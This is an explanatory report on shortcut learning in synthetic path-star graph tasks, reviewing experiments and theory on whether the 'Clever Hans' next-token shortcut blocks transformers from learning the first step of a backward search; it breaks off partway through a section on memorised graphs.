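# Shortcut learning in synthetic graph tasks: do learned shortcuts block the intended skill?

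## What is a shortcut, and what would it mean for one to block learning?

Shortcut learning is the tendency of neural networks to fit their training data with a simpler rule than the one their designers intended. A network trained to recognise cows may learn to recognise grass instead, because most photographs of cows have grass in them. Much of the research concerns image classifiers and language models, which typically score well in the laboratory and badly outside it when they rely on a shortcut. A smaller body of work studies shortcuts in artificial puzzles about graphs. A graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). In a typical puzzle, a small language model receives a list of edges and must produce the route from one node to another. On some of these puzzles, models learn to continue a route when given its beginning, but never learn to begin it themselves.

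Researchers disagree about why the models never learn to search. Some think the trick of continuing the route prevents the model from learning to search. Others think the model could not have learned to search from that training data either way, and that the trick is just the part it could learn. The model would fail the same way under either account, so telling them apart requires careful definitions of "shortcut" and "prevents".

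### The 2020 definition

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts in a way that work on graph tasks still cites. It sorts decision rules, which are mappings from inputs to outputs, by the tests they pass. Some rules fail on the training data itself. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which is overfitting. A shortcut passes both of those tests and fails only when the new examples differ systematically from the training data. The intended solution works on those examples too.

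In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this data: judging by shape, counting white pixels (the moons were smaller), or using position. The network learned to use position. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to guessing when the layout changed. Geirhos and colleagues point out that nothing in the training pictures showed which rule they wanted the network to learn.

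Graph tasks have since turned up shortcuts that this definition misses. *MINAR* (2026), which presents a method for finding the parts of a graph-processing network responsible for its output, describes a network trained to compute both how far each node lies from a source node and whether the node is reachable from that source. Reachability has its own textbook algorithm, breadth-first search, which spreads outward from the source one layer of neighbours at a time. The network instead took the distance it was already computing, multiplied it by a negative number and compared the result with a threshold. Removing the component that did this cut test accuracy to 82 percent, the score for calling every node reachable. Yet the rule held up on a large test set unlike the training data, so it is not a shortcut by the 2020 criterion.

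The shortcut at the centre of the dispute about graph search falls outside the definition for the opposite reason, since models that rely on it fail even on new examples from the same source as their training data. A definition that covers both cases has to depend on what the task's designers intended to teach, not on which tests a model passes. In this report, a shortcut is a rule that fits much or all of the training signal without the computation that the designers meant to teach, and the intended skill is that computation.

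### Why artificial graphs suit the question

Many graph problems have a known exact rule for solving them, unlike the problem of recognising a cow. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, give this as one reason for studying connectivity, the problem of deciding whether any path joins two nodes. A program can solve it by repeatedly multiplying the table that records which nodes share an edge. They add that simple heuristics exist for the problem, so an experimenter can check which rule a model has learned. They also rely on earlier proofs that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can carry out the algorithm if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes. So when a network with enough layers fails, the cause is how it learned, because some setting of its weights would have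 solved the problem.

Data are also practically unlimited. With 100 labels to choose from, even a seven-node graph can be labeled in about 80 trillion ways, before shuffling the edges. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) generated new graphs throughout training, 100 million examples per run, so a model could gain little from memorizing them. Every model also started from random weights, so earlier training on ordinary text could neither help nor hinder it. With a commercial language model, an experimenter can rarely rule out either memorization or the effects of earlier training.

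### Next-token prediction and teacher forcing

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or, in these puzzles, node labels. Next-token prediction means training the model to predict each token from the tokens before it. At every position the model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and training adjusts the weights so that the correct token gets a higher one. For a prompt x and a correct answer r₁, r₂, and so on, the quantity that training reduces is the loss

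$$L = -\sum_i \ln p(r_i \mid x, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

The correct token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, and it adds more the lower that probability was.

For shortcuts, the important part of the formula is the list to the right of the bar. During training, the earlier answer tokens r₁ to rᵢ₋₁ come from the correct answer, which is called teacher forcing. The model predicts the fourth token after seeing the three correct ones, even if it would have written three different ones itself. In use, it has to produce those earlier tokens itself and continue from them. This difference does little obvious harm for much ordinary text, but on some puzzles, seeing the correct earlier tokens makes most of the answer trivial to predict.

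### A worked example

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a task on path-star graphs to show this. A path-star graph has D separate arms leaving one start node. Each arm has M nodes, counting the start, so the graph has D(M − 1) + 1 nodes. The model gets the edges in random order, the start node, and a target node at the end of one arm. It must write out the arm that leads to the target.

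Take two arms of four nodes each, 7-3-9-4 and 7-1-8-2, with start 7 and target 4. The prompt might list the edges as

8→2, 7→3, 9→4, 1→8, 7→1, 3→9

and then give the start and the target. The correct answer is 7, 3, 9, 4. The opening 7 is a copy from the prompt, which leaves three tokens to predict.

The last two are easy. When the model has to predict 9, teacher forcing has already put 3 in front of it, and only one edge in the list begins with 3. Looking up that edge gives 9. Looking up the one edge that begins with 9 gives 4. (The model could also copy the 4 from the prompt. Frydenlund notes that when all graphs are the same size, the start and the target always fall at the same places in the answer.)

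Predicting 3 is different because two edges begin with the previous token, 7, and lead to 3 and 1. Nothing about those edges favours either one, so the choice depends on the target. The direct method is to work backwards from the target: the edge that ends in 4 is 9→4, and the edge that ends in 9 is 3→9, so 3 is the node after 7. This takes two backward lookups, and an arm of M nodes takes M − 2, each using the result of the one before. A model could also trace every arm forward from 7 and keep the one that reaches 4, but it would have to keep track of all the arms at once. The node next to the start on the correct arm is the only one in the answer that requires a choice, and from here on "the first step" means that node.

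| Token to predict | Correct tokens already in front | What finds it | Loss with forward lookups only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | two backward lookups from 4 | ln 2, about 0.69 |
| 9 | 7, 3 | one forward lookup from 3 | about 0 |
| 4 | 7, 3, 9 | one forward lookup from 9 | about 0 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan named the forward lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but actually stopped tapping when its trainer gave an involuntary cue. The cheat is to find the one edge that leaves the node just revealed and write down the node at its other end. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes it as a local rule that depends on having part of the true answer as input, whereas the intended solution needs only the prompt.

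The loss figures in the table follow from a short calculation. Suppose a model has learned only the cheat. For the first step, it can narrow the answer to the two neighbours of 7, but it has no information about which is right. Its average loss is lowest when it gives each a probability of one half, which makes the loss −ln(1/2) = ln 2 every time. Any uneven split gives a higher average loss. For example, a model that always put 90 percent on one neighbour and 10 percent on the other would average about 1.20.

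A model that spreads its guesses evenly over the seven labels has a loss of ln 7, about 1.95, on each of the three tokens, or 5.84 in total. The cheat reduces the total to 0.69, removing 88 percent of the loss without any search. When a model that uses the cheat has to write an answer unaided, it starts with 3 half the time and produces the correct path. The other half, it starts with 1 and follows the wrong arm to 2, so it scores 50 percent. With D arms, the remaining loss is ln D and the score is 1/D, the chance level.

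Trained models' results roughly match this calculation. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models scored close to chance on most of their graphs, and Frydenlund reports that models which fail the task spread their probability evenly over the nodes next to the start. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on two-arm graphs stayed at 50 percent under next-token training for every amount of training data they tried.

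A model with a fixed set of training graphs can memorise the first step for each of them. Its training loss then goes to zero as well, and only new graphs reveal that it is guessing. If the experimenter keeps generating fresh graphs, memorising no longer works and the ln 2 loss remains. This failure is stranger than the one with the stars and moons, where the position rule completely satisfied the training objective and left no training pressure to learn anything else. With fresh graphs, every example penalises the model on the first step, and the model still does not learn it.

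### Shortcuts for other tokens, and rival rules

The Clever Hans cheat correctly predicts the nodes after the first step. Given 3, for example, the next node is 9. A model with the full skill would still benefit from the cheat, since after choosing 3 it has to write 9 and 4, and following the edges is a good way to do that. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that a model with a perfect cheat would score 100 percent if someone set its first step correctly. To become a good solver, such a model has to learn to choose the first step, but it doesn't have to unlearn the cheat.

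Other shortcuts are alternative rules for answering the same question as the intended skill. One is to judge two nodes connected because both have many edges, which Ye and colleagues analyse. Another is the position rule for stars and moons. A model that relies on such a rule has to abandon it, or at least override it wherever it disagrees with the intended skill.

A rival rule can directly block the skill. On every example where the rule already gives the right answer, the loss is low, so training does little to push the network toward anything better. The Clever Hans cheat cannot block the skill this way, because it never affects the loss on the first step. Any harm it does must be indirect, either through its effect on the training signal on the other tokens or through the state in which it leaves the network.

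A model can learn a shortcut that covers most of the output and still learn the intended rule later, at least when that rule is a short formula and not a chain of lookups. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) concerns number sequences in which a fixed formula gives each term from the few terms before it. Such sequences often obey a second formula that reaches further back. This longer formula also predicts the later terms, but it cannot produce the earliest predictions because too few terms precede them. The number of predictions it misses is its delay. With intermediate delays, the models learned the longer formula first and the original one later.

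### Three readings of "blocks"

Frydenlund's paper leaves open, in its limitations section, whether learned shortcuts "actively harm learning the desired task" or are "just benign symptoms of other issues". A footnote elsewhere in the paper favors the second view: "Shortcuts are probably the symptom, not the illness." The abstract, however, attributes the failure to a learned shortcut that absorbs training supervision. *Excessive Supervision and Shortcuts Prevent In-domain Learning of Trivial Graph Search*, a workshop version of the same work, makes a similar claim in its title. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because "the shortcut blocks the skill" can mean at least two things, and someone may accept one and doubt the other.

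Blocking can mean absorption, where the shortcut removes training signal that could have helped the model learn the skill. The tokens 9 and 4 are part of the correct arm, so in principle predicting them could help the model learn the backward search. A model that found 9 by stepping back from 4 would be doing one of the two backward lookups it needs to find 3. But once the shortcut predicts 9 from 3, the loss on 9 is near zero and provides no further signal. The model must then learn both lookups together from the first step alone, where getting only one right does no better than chance. Bachmann and Nagarajan hold this view. If it is right, removing the shortcut while keeping 9 and 4 as training targets should let the model learn the skill, because those tokens would provide useful signal again.

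Blocking can also mean interference, where the problem lies in the network rather than the signal. A model that has learned the cheat is then less able to learn the first step than a fresh model given the same remaining signal. For instance, learning the cheat might move the weights to a region from which small adjustments no longer lead to the backward search. Bachmann and Nagarajan raise this possibility, describing it as a bad local minimum, and reject it. If interference were the only obstacle, the first step would be learnable on its own. A fresh model trained only on that step should then succeed where the model with the cheat fails, and removing the cheat should help even if the easy tokens are removed too.

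On the symptom view, the shortcut blocks nothing, because the training signal was never enough to teach the backward search, with or without the shortcut. A model that learns everything it can from that signal ends up with the shortcut. If this view is right, removing the shortcut and changing nothing else should leave the score at 1/D. The model would do worse on the tokens it used to get right, or find some other trick for them.

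| Reading | Cheat unavailable, 9 and 4 still training targets | Fresh model trained on the first step alone |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | learns the skill | stays at chance |
| Interference | learns the skill | learns the skill |
| Symptom view | stays at chance | stays at chance |

Each of these predictions assumes that only one reading holds. Absorption and interference could both occur, and either could be partial, delaying the skill instead of preventing it. A single run that ends at chance is also weak evidence that a longer run would end there.

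The right-hand column describes an experiment that anyone can run. The middle column is much harder to test because it requires a model that cannot do forward lookups but is otherwise in the same position, and experimenters have no direct way to create one. They can hide the 3 from the input when the model has to predict 9, which removes the cheat for that token because the forward lookup has nothing to start from. But this also changes the training data. Predicting 9 with the 3 hidden takes one backward lookup from 4, which is a shorter version of the problem that the model could not solve. Frydenlund calls this kind of help subtask decomposition, meaning a training signal that rewards partial versions of the skill so that the model can learn it in stages.

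If the model now learns to choose the right arm, a defender of absorption will say that the shorter exercise was in the answer all along, but the cheat kept the model from learning from it. Frydenlund replies that the model learned because of the exercise, and that a model given such exercises in some other way can learn the task with the cheat still in place.

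## What is the case that the shortcut causes the failure?

The dispute began when Bachmann and Nagarajan set out to correct a common complaint about language models, that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each token has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has about an 87 percent chance of containing a mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan pointed out that this complaint concerns only how a model uses what it has learned, and that a separate program could fix the problem by spotting mistakes and backing up. They argued that teacher forcing can cause a worse problem, in which the model never learns to predict the right next token.

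Almost all of the failure on path-star graphs comes from choosing the first step, and errors hardly accumulate after it. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct first step, a small transformer completed arms as long as 40 nodes with barely any loss of accuracy.

### Why the easy tokens might matter

Bachmann and Nagarajan explain the failure by absorption, meaning that the model fits 9 and 4 with the Clever Hans cheat before it can learn backward search from those tokens. They expect the model to learn the cheat quickly because it is simple, requiring little more than an induction head, a common transformer mechanism that finds an earlier copy of the current token and outputs the token that followed it. More data would not help, because the cheat works on every graph.

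That leaves the first step. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the indecipherable token and describe its loss as all-or-nothing, because one wrong lookup leads to an arbitrary node.

This argument concerns a hypothetical point early in training when the model could still learn the first step from the whole arm. The cheat then uses up the signal the model would have needed to do so. Frydenlund (2024) clarifies this in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, after corresponding with one of the argument's two authors.

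### How hard is the first step?

Bachmann and Nagarajan state the difficulty as a proposition. Let C be a set of candidate subroutines, or small operations that a model might learn. For example, one family of candidates finds a given node in the edge list and outputs the token some fixed number of places before it. Only one choice of that number gives the correct backward lookup. Suppose a task requires l subroutines in a row, and changing any one of them completely changes the opening tokens of the answer. Then learning the task from those opening tokens alone takes time

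$$\Omega(|C|^{l})$$

The time grows at least as fast as the number of possible sequences of l subroutines. On a path-star graph, the first step is the only opening token that matters, and l is the number of backward lookups, M − 2.

With 10 candidates for each lookup, the model must search 10² = 100 sequences for 2 lookups and 10¹⁰, or ten billion, for 10 lookups. If it got separate feedback on each lookup, it could learn them one at a time, trying at most 10 candidates for each, or at most 20 in total for 2 lookups and 100 for 10. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the cheat deprives the model of this feedback.

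They do not give a formal proof, and they list several exceptions. One is a model with a built-in tendency to use the same subroutine at every step, which would have only 10 sequences to try, however long the arm. This exception could well apply here, since the path-star task repeats one lookup. Earlier training on worked solutions could also help, as could short arms.

Another exception is a graph so small that the training set covers most of the possible orders of its edges. The model could then memorise where the answer appears in each order, without learning to search. The smallest graph tested has two arms of five nodes, so it has 8 edges and 8! = 40,320 possible orders. The training set had 200,000 graphs, so memorising the orders could in principle have produced a high score, but no model achieved one.

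The proposition also has trouble with short arms. An arm of five nodes needs only three lookups, so 10 candidates would give 1,000 sequences. It is hard to see why a search that small would defeat a model that sees 200,000 graphs up to 500 times each. The set of candidates would have to be much larger than 10, and Bachmann and Nagarajan do not estimate its size. Their proposition gives a reason for longer arms to be harder, but it doesn't explain why models already fail at five nodes. (Later work, which Frydenlund cites, supports the claim of hardness in another way, by encoding the notoriously difficult parity problem as a first-step task.)

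### The original experiments

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained each model on 200,000 graphs of one fixed shape, with node labels drawn from 100 values. They tested it on new graphs of the same shape, so unfamiliar sizes could not explain a failure. They used three models:

- GPT-Mini, a 12-layer transformer that started from random weights.
- GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer transformer with earlier training on ordinary text.
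- Mamba, a recurrent network, which reads a sequence by updating a running summary of it. It also started from random weights.

Models sometimes learn a general rule long after they have fit their training data. To allow for this, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the less compute-intensive models for up to 500 epochs, or passes through the data. GPT-2 Large usually fit the data perfectly after about 10.

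On graphs with up to ten arms, all three models fit the training data perfectly but scored close to 1/D on new graphs. Their scores ranged from 48.5 to 49.8 percent with two arms, from 19.1 to 20.2 percent with five and from 8.1 to 10.3 percent with ten.

In another test, Bachmann and Nagarajan checked whether the models had learned the cheat by replacing the first step with a random neighbour of the start node and letting the model continue. A model that uses the cheat should follow that neighbour's arm to its end, even if the arm leads away from the target. On the same graphs, the models did this 95.9 to 100 percent of the time.

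With two arms, the random neighbour is the correct one half the time, so a model that followed only the correct arm would have scored 50 percent. GPT-Mini scored 99.7 percent on two arms of five nodes, so when the random neighbour was on the wrong arm, the model followed that arm at least 99.4 percent of the time.

The results were different on graphs with 20 arms, where all the models struggled to fit the training data and scored zero on the test for the cheat. These runs therefore provide little evidence about what happens once a model has learned the cheat. GPT-2 Large's zero is also hard to reconcile with its producing the correct arm 3.5 percent of the time on these graphs, which it could hardly do if it were never able to follow an arm.

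### Hiding the answer and reversing it

These results show that the models learned the shortcut and failed at the first step, but not that the shortcut caused the failure. Bachmann and Nagarajan therefore changed the training in two ways.

Teacherless training makes the cheat impossible by replacing each earlier answer token in the input with the same dummy token, while keeping the original targets. The model also gets dummy tokens at test time, so it has to work out the whole arm from the prompt alone. Other researchers had devised this method to make language models generate text faster.

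GPT-2 Large learned four of the six graph shapes this way, scoring between 97.8 and 99.9 percent. GPT-Mini learned only the smallest, and Mamba learned none. Every other combination of model and graph scored zero, and in most of these cases the model could not fit the training data. These scores are below chance because the models could not reliably write out any arm, right or wrong.

In a successful run with five arms of five nodes, GPT-2 Large learned the later nodes of the arm before the earlier ones. A model learning to search backwards should do this, since the node just before the target takes one lookup and each earlier node takes one more. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, which Nagarajan wrote with other colleagues, reproduces both the original failure and this order of learning. Bachmann and Nagarajan concluded that the cheat had been absorbing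 training signal that the model needed to learn the first step.

The other change reversed the target sequence, so the model had to write 4, 9, 3, 7 instead of 7, 3, 9, 4. Teacher forcing stayed in place, and the model could still find each new node with a single lookup. But the lookups now ran backwards from the end of the path, so the model never had to choose between arms. Of the 15 combinations of model and graph, 13 scored above 96 percent. The exceptions were GPT-Mini and Mamba on graphs with 20 arms.

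The table gives the accuracy on new graphs, in percent. Each cell lists GPT-Mini, GPT-2 Large and Mamba in that order.

| Arms × nodes per arm | Chance | Standard training | Teacherless | Reversed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 50 | 49.8 / 48.9 / 48.5 | 99.9 / 99.9 / 0 | 99.7 / 99.9 / 98.5 |
| 2 × 20 | 50 | 49.1 / 49.2 / 48.7 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 99.8 / 99.9 / 96.2 |
| 5 × 5 | 20 | 19.1 / 19.4 / 20.2 | 0 / 99.0 / 0 | 100 / 99.6 / 99.1 |
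| 10 × 5 | 10 | 8.1 / 10.3 / 9.3 | 0 / 97.8 / 0 | 99.8 / 99.8 / 99.5 |
| 20 × 5 | 5 | 0 / 3.5 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 99.9 / 0 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried both changes on three-digit addition. Teacherless training needed fewer steps than standard training, and reversing the digits of the sum needed fewer still. They suspect that some form of the cheat slows standard training on addition too, but they find it harder to identify. One possibility is that the leading digits of the sum help predict the later ones. For example, if two single digits add up to 10 or more, the last digit of the sum is more likely to be small.

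### Replications and other kinds of model

Frydenlund repeated the path-star experiment in 2024 with a six-layer transformer and two million training graphs, ten times as many as before. All the arms had five nodes, and each setting had 11 runs. No run learned the task with two to five arms, but every run learned it when the target was reversed.

Frydenlund also plotted how accuracy on each token changed during training on three-arm graphs. The models learned the start node first and the target node second, both by copying from the prompt. They then used the cheat to learn the nodes between the first step and the target. Accuracy on the first step rose for the training graphs as the models memorised them, but stayed at chance for new graphs.

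This is the order that Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument predicts, but the symptom view predicts it too.

Other results in the same paper show that models can learn the first step along with the cheat when the first step is easy. In one variation, Frydenlund kept the edges of each arm together and in order, and shuffled only the arms. The model could then find the first step by looking a fixed number of places back from the target in the edge list. Training still used teacher forcing, and the cheat was still available. All 11 runs learned the task with two arms, but only 4 did with three arms, and 1 each with four and five. When Frydenlund also put the start and target before the edge list, every run succeeded for each number of arms.

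*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* supports this with a different task. Each model memorised a single graph during training instead of getting an edge list in the prompt. The models then learned to write out full paths under ordinary teacher forcing, scoring as high as 100 percent on unseen paths in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. They learned the nodes of the path in no particular order. If they had succeeded because the shortcut was slow to learn, leaving time for the later tokens to teach backward search, they should have learned the later nodes first, as in teacherless training. The paper concludes that the first step was easier in this version of the task.

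In Frydenlund's 2024 experiments, other types of transformer also sometimes succeeded with fully shuffled edges. In the transformers discussed so far, each position can use information only from earlier positions, so the model's representation of an edge cannot include information about edges later in the list. An encoder-decoder model removes this limit for the prompt but still writes its answer from left to right under teacher forcing. It learned the task only when the training data repeated each graph with a different target, which made it clearer that the answer depends on the target. Even then, it succeeded in just 1 of 11 runs with two arms and 3 of 11 with three. Repeating each graph with two other targets raised the number of successful three-arm runs to 5 of 11.

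These successes are unreliable, but they matter because the cheat was available in every run. Either the training signal left over after the cheat is sometimes enough to learn from, or the cheat absorbs less of the signal than Bachmann and Nagarajan suppose.

Encoder-only models, in which every position can use information from every other, did much better. With extra layers and repeated graphs, they learned the task in every run with two, three and five arms, and in 10 of 11 runs with four arms. But their training hides random parts of the answer, so the cheat is often unavailable, which makes their success weaker evidence that a model can learn the first step despite the cheat.

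Ordinary left-to-right transformers can also learn the task on shuffled edges. Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, trained them on a constant supply of new graphs, up to 50 million per run. They also trained the models to predict the edge list, whereas Bachmann and Nagarajan trained theirs only on the answer. The models exceeded 95 percent accuracy, though the number of graphs they needed rose quickly with graph size. Trainin and colleagues report that the loss on the edge list was critical. Predicting the list may train the model to track which nodes are connected.

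These results rule out the strongest version of the original argument, that teacher forcing makes the task impossible to learn. A weaker version could still be true, that the cheat makes learning much slower by removing useful training signal.

Researchers disagree about how far the problem extends beyond graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan speculate, without testing it, that a model trained on novels could learn to write a plot's resolution from the backstory before it, yet never learn to plan the two together. Frydenlund doubts that the problem extends to tasks in general, and expects it mainly in graph tasks where the model has to rebuild the graph from shuffled edges.

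### Do the interventions show that the cheat was to blame?

Teacherless training removes the shortcut by hiding the earlier tokens, and some models then learn the first step. The simplest form of the symptom view does not predict this. But hiding the tokens also breaks the task into subtasks. On longer arms, predicting the hidden nodes becomes a series of exercises, each requiring one more lookup than the last. In 2025, Frydenlund argued that these exercises explain why teacherless training works when it does.

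Absorption also predicts that teacherless training will help, so the cases where it does help don't favor either explanation. Teacherless training succeeded in only 5 of the 18 combinations of model and graph, so removing the cheat is not enough. Four of the five successes used GPT-2 Large, which was the largest model and the only pretrained one, so it is unclear which of these advantages mattered.

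Reversing the target is even weaker evidence that the cheat causes the failure, because it leaves the cheat in place. The model can still look up each node from the previous one, which is the correct way to solve the task in this direction. Reversal instead removes the need to do several lookups before writing anything. Its success shows that models can easily learn single backward lookups when each one has its own target token. This supports the claim that the first step is hard because it combines several lookups into one prediction, but that claim is also consistent with the cheat being only a symptom.

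A further experiment by Frydenlund suggests that the order of the target tokens does much of the work. Models could list the nodes of the correct arm in any order before giving their answer. Listing them backwards from the target would have made the task easy, but the models did not discover this. Some runs succeeded on small graphs in other ways. The backward order is not always so hard to find, however. Trainin and colleagues also trained diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens in any order, and these learned to work back from the target without any instruction to do so. (Methods that train a model to predict several future tokens at once, such as the one Huang and colleagues study, raise the same question about what the extra targets teach.)

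Both interventions are consistent with absorption, but neither provides evidence of interference, because neither compares a model that has learned the cheat with a fresh one given the same signal. Bachmann and Nagarajan reject interference because of a separate experiment, in which they trained a model on only the first step.

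## Can the first step be learned when nothing else is trained?

Training a model on the first step alone removes the Clever Hans cheat, which predicts later nodes, without hiding any of the input. The model gets the usual prompt, with its shuffled edges, start and target, but is trained to produce only one token. If it still fails, a learned cheat cannot be the cause.

Training the first step alone can show directly that interference is not the only obstacle, but it cannot distinguish absorption from the symptom view, because both predict failure.

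### With the graph in the prompt

Bachmann and Nagarajan ran the test on GPT-2 Large, with the same number of graphs and the same settings as before. On graphs with two arms, the model scored 50.2 percent when each arm had five nodes and 50.4 percent when each had 20. On graphs with more arms, each of five nodes, it scored 18.9 percent with five arms, 10.4 percent with ten and 4.5 percent with 20. All five scores are close to chance and within 1.3 points of what the same model scored after training on the whole arm.

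Frydenlund repeated the test in 2024 with a six-layer transformer, two million graphs and 11 runs for each number of arms from two to five. All 44 runs failed, and in each the model overfit, so its loss on new graphs rose while its loss on the training graphs fell.

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, by Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, reports the same failure in an appendix, for 12-layer transformers on small graphs. It describes the first token as hard to learn "in isolation". That could mean that the models trained on the first token alone, or that they trained on the whole arm and the researchers scored the first token separately. The description of the training points to the first meaning: in first-token-only experiments, the loss covers only the first position. (The paper gives this as a general rule and does not repeat it for the runs with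 the graph in the prompt.)

So interference from the shortcut cannot be the whole explanation. It could still be part of it, but this comparison cannot show that, because the fresh model already scores at chance and a model with the shortcut has no room to do worse. Detecting interference would require a version of the task at which the fresh model succeeds.

Bachmann and Nagarajan took the result as support for absorption. In their view, the cheat reduces the task to the first step, and the first step is hard. Frydenlund focused on the difficulty of the first step. If a model fails when the target is its only clue to the correct arm, the interesting question is why that clue is not enough, and Frydenlund calls the cheat "a red-herring" for that question.

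The models are unlikely to have failed mainly because they had too few graphs and memorised them. Bachmann and Nagarajan did use fixed training sets in their first-step-only runs, as did Frydenlund. But in 2025, Frydenlund trained models on whole arms with a constant supply of new graphs, and they still failed on graphs of nine nodes with only nine labels to choose from. Once a model has learned the cheat, training on whole arms is almost the same as training on the first step, because the first step accounts for nearly all of the remaining loss.

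Transformers of this kind can compute the first step, although training does not find a way to do it. Frydenlund showed this in 2024 by writing solutions in RASP, a small programming language in which every valid program corresponds to some transformer. The program for left-to-right transformers is more complicated than the others because these models can pass information only forwards, so they need separate rules for edges that come before and after the edge they connect to.

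### Parity in a star graph

*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a training method that also predicts backwards, gives a mathematical reason for the difficulty. It shows that choosing the first step can amount to computing parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of ones.

The construction turns a bit string into a graph with two arms. The start is node 0, and the nodes at distance i from it are i and −i. Each bit determines how one pair of nodes connects to the next. If the bit is 0, the edges run straight, for example from 1 to 2 and from −1 to −2. If it is 1, they cross, from 1 to −2 and from −1 to 2. The target is always the last positive node.

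Three bits need four pairs of nodes and the start, which makes nine nodes, the same size as the smallest graph in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments. (The published proof starts from a string of n bits, but the construction uses only n − 1 of them.) For the string 101, the graph looks like this:

```
          first bit 1   second bit 0    third bit 1

        1 ---.   .---  2 -----------  3 ---.   .---  4  target
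       /      \ /                           \ /
start 0        X                             X
       \      / \                           / \
       -1 ---'   '--- -2 ----------- -3 ---'   '--- -4
```

Going back from 4, the path crosses to the negative side at the third bit, stays there at the second and crosses back at the first. It arrives at 1. Two crossings cancel out, so the first step is 1 whenever the number of ones is even and −1 whenever it is odd. Changing any single bit changes the answer:

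| Bits | Number of ones | Path to the target | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 2 | 0, 1, −2, −3, 4 | 1 |
| 001 | 1 | 0, −1, −2, −3, 4 | −1 |
| 111 | 3 | 0, −1, 2, −3, 4 | −1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0, −1, 2, 3, 4 | −1 |

Parity is hard for networks to learn by gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce the loss. On random strings, a rule that ignores even one bit is right exactly half the time, so a nearly correct rule does no better than guessing. Hu and colleagues cite a conjecture that the number of examples and the computation needed to learn parity grow exponentially with the length of the string.

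They present their theorem as evidence that the cheat hinders learning, because once a model has perfected the cheat, only the first step is left to learn, and that step is at least as hard as parity. But the theorem concerns only the first step and would also hold for a model that had never learned the cheat, so it is equally consistent with the symptom view and with absorption.

With two arms, the constructed graphs are more like the randomly drawn graphs in the experiments than they look. Giving the nodes of the graph for 101 random labels and shuffling its edges produces an ordinary random path-star graph. A model that solved random graphs could therefore be used to compute parity.

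Turning a finished graph solver into a parity calculator doesn't show that the solver is as hard to train as a parity network. Parity is easy to compute, since a program only has to count the ones. Learning it from examples by gradient descent is hard, and how hard depends on the examples. A network trained on shuffled edges with random labels gets different inputs, and different weight updates, from one trained on bit strings. Noroozizadeh and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the reduction. They cite recent proofs that gradient descent struggles with the full parity function, and hold that the reduction extends this difficulty to tasks with the graph in the prompt.

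Neither reading easily explains the results on small graphs. An arm of five nodes corresponds to three bits, which can form only eight strings. Parity on so few bits is not hard for a neural network, yet the models fail on these graphs.

The order of the edges also matters in a way that parity does not explain. The construction works for any order, including lists in which each arm's edges appear from start to end, mixed in with edges from other arms. But Frydenlund found in 2025 that left-to-right models can learn the task with such lists. So on small graphs, much of the difficulty seems to lie in recovering the arms from a fully shuffled list.

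### The sensitivity conjecture

Parity is an extreme example of a sensitive function, one whose output can change completely after a small change to the input. The path-star task is also sensitive. In the graph with arms 7-3-9-4 and 7-1-8-2, changing the target from 4 to 2 changes the first step from 3 to 1, although every edge stays the same. Frydenlund conjectured in 2024 that this dependence on a single token makes the first step hard, since transformers are known to have trouble learning sensitive functions. In 2025 Frydenlund linked the conjecture to the parity construction.

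Sensitivity could also do harm indirectly, by encouraging overfitting. For two arms of five nodes and 100 possible labels, Frydenlund's formula gives about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ combinations of graph and target. Two million training examples will almost never include the same graph with two different targets, so a model can link the answer to some other node that happened to be in the prompt. Repeating each graph with a different target should prevent this. It did stop left-to-right models from overfitting on graphs with three or more arms, but they still never learned the task when the edges were shuffled.

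The evidence for sensitivity as the direct cause is weak. Frydenlund tested it in 2024 on encoder-only models, some of which were given part of the correct answer during training while others were given none. Seeing correct tokens should make a prediction less dependent on the target, so if the conjecture is right, the models without them should do worse. The two groups had identical success rates with two, three and four arms (100, 100 and 91 percent). They differed only with five arms, where the rates were 100 and 64 percent. Frydenlund called these results potential counter-evidence, but suspected that a larger gap would appear with longer arms.

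The other test, in 2025, put several nodes from the correct arm in the training prompts instead of only the target. Models then learned the task on small graphs, as the conjecture predicts. But they did even better when the prompt contained just one node, drawn at random from the arm, although the answer again depended on a single token. Frydenlund concluded that the random node helped through subtask decomposition, because a node closer to the start requires a shorter search. The conjecture remains open, partly because the extra nodes may have added noise that masked a benefit, and partly because nobody has yet formally defined the task's sensitivity.

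### When the model memorises the graph

Noroozizadeh and colleagues got very different results in a version of the task where each model memorises a single graph. The prompt then contains only the target and a few dummy tokens that allow the model extra computation.

The researchers trained the model on a mix of single edges, which were meant to make it memorise the whole graph, and complete arms for only 75 percent of the targets. They then tested it on the remaining targets. The model had seen every edge on the way to these targets, but never a whole path.

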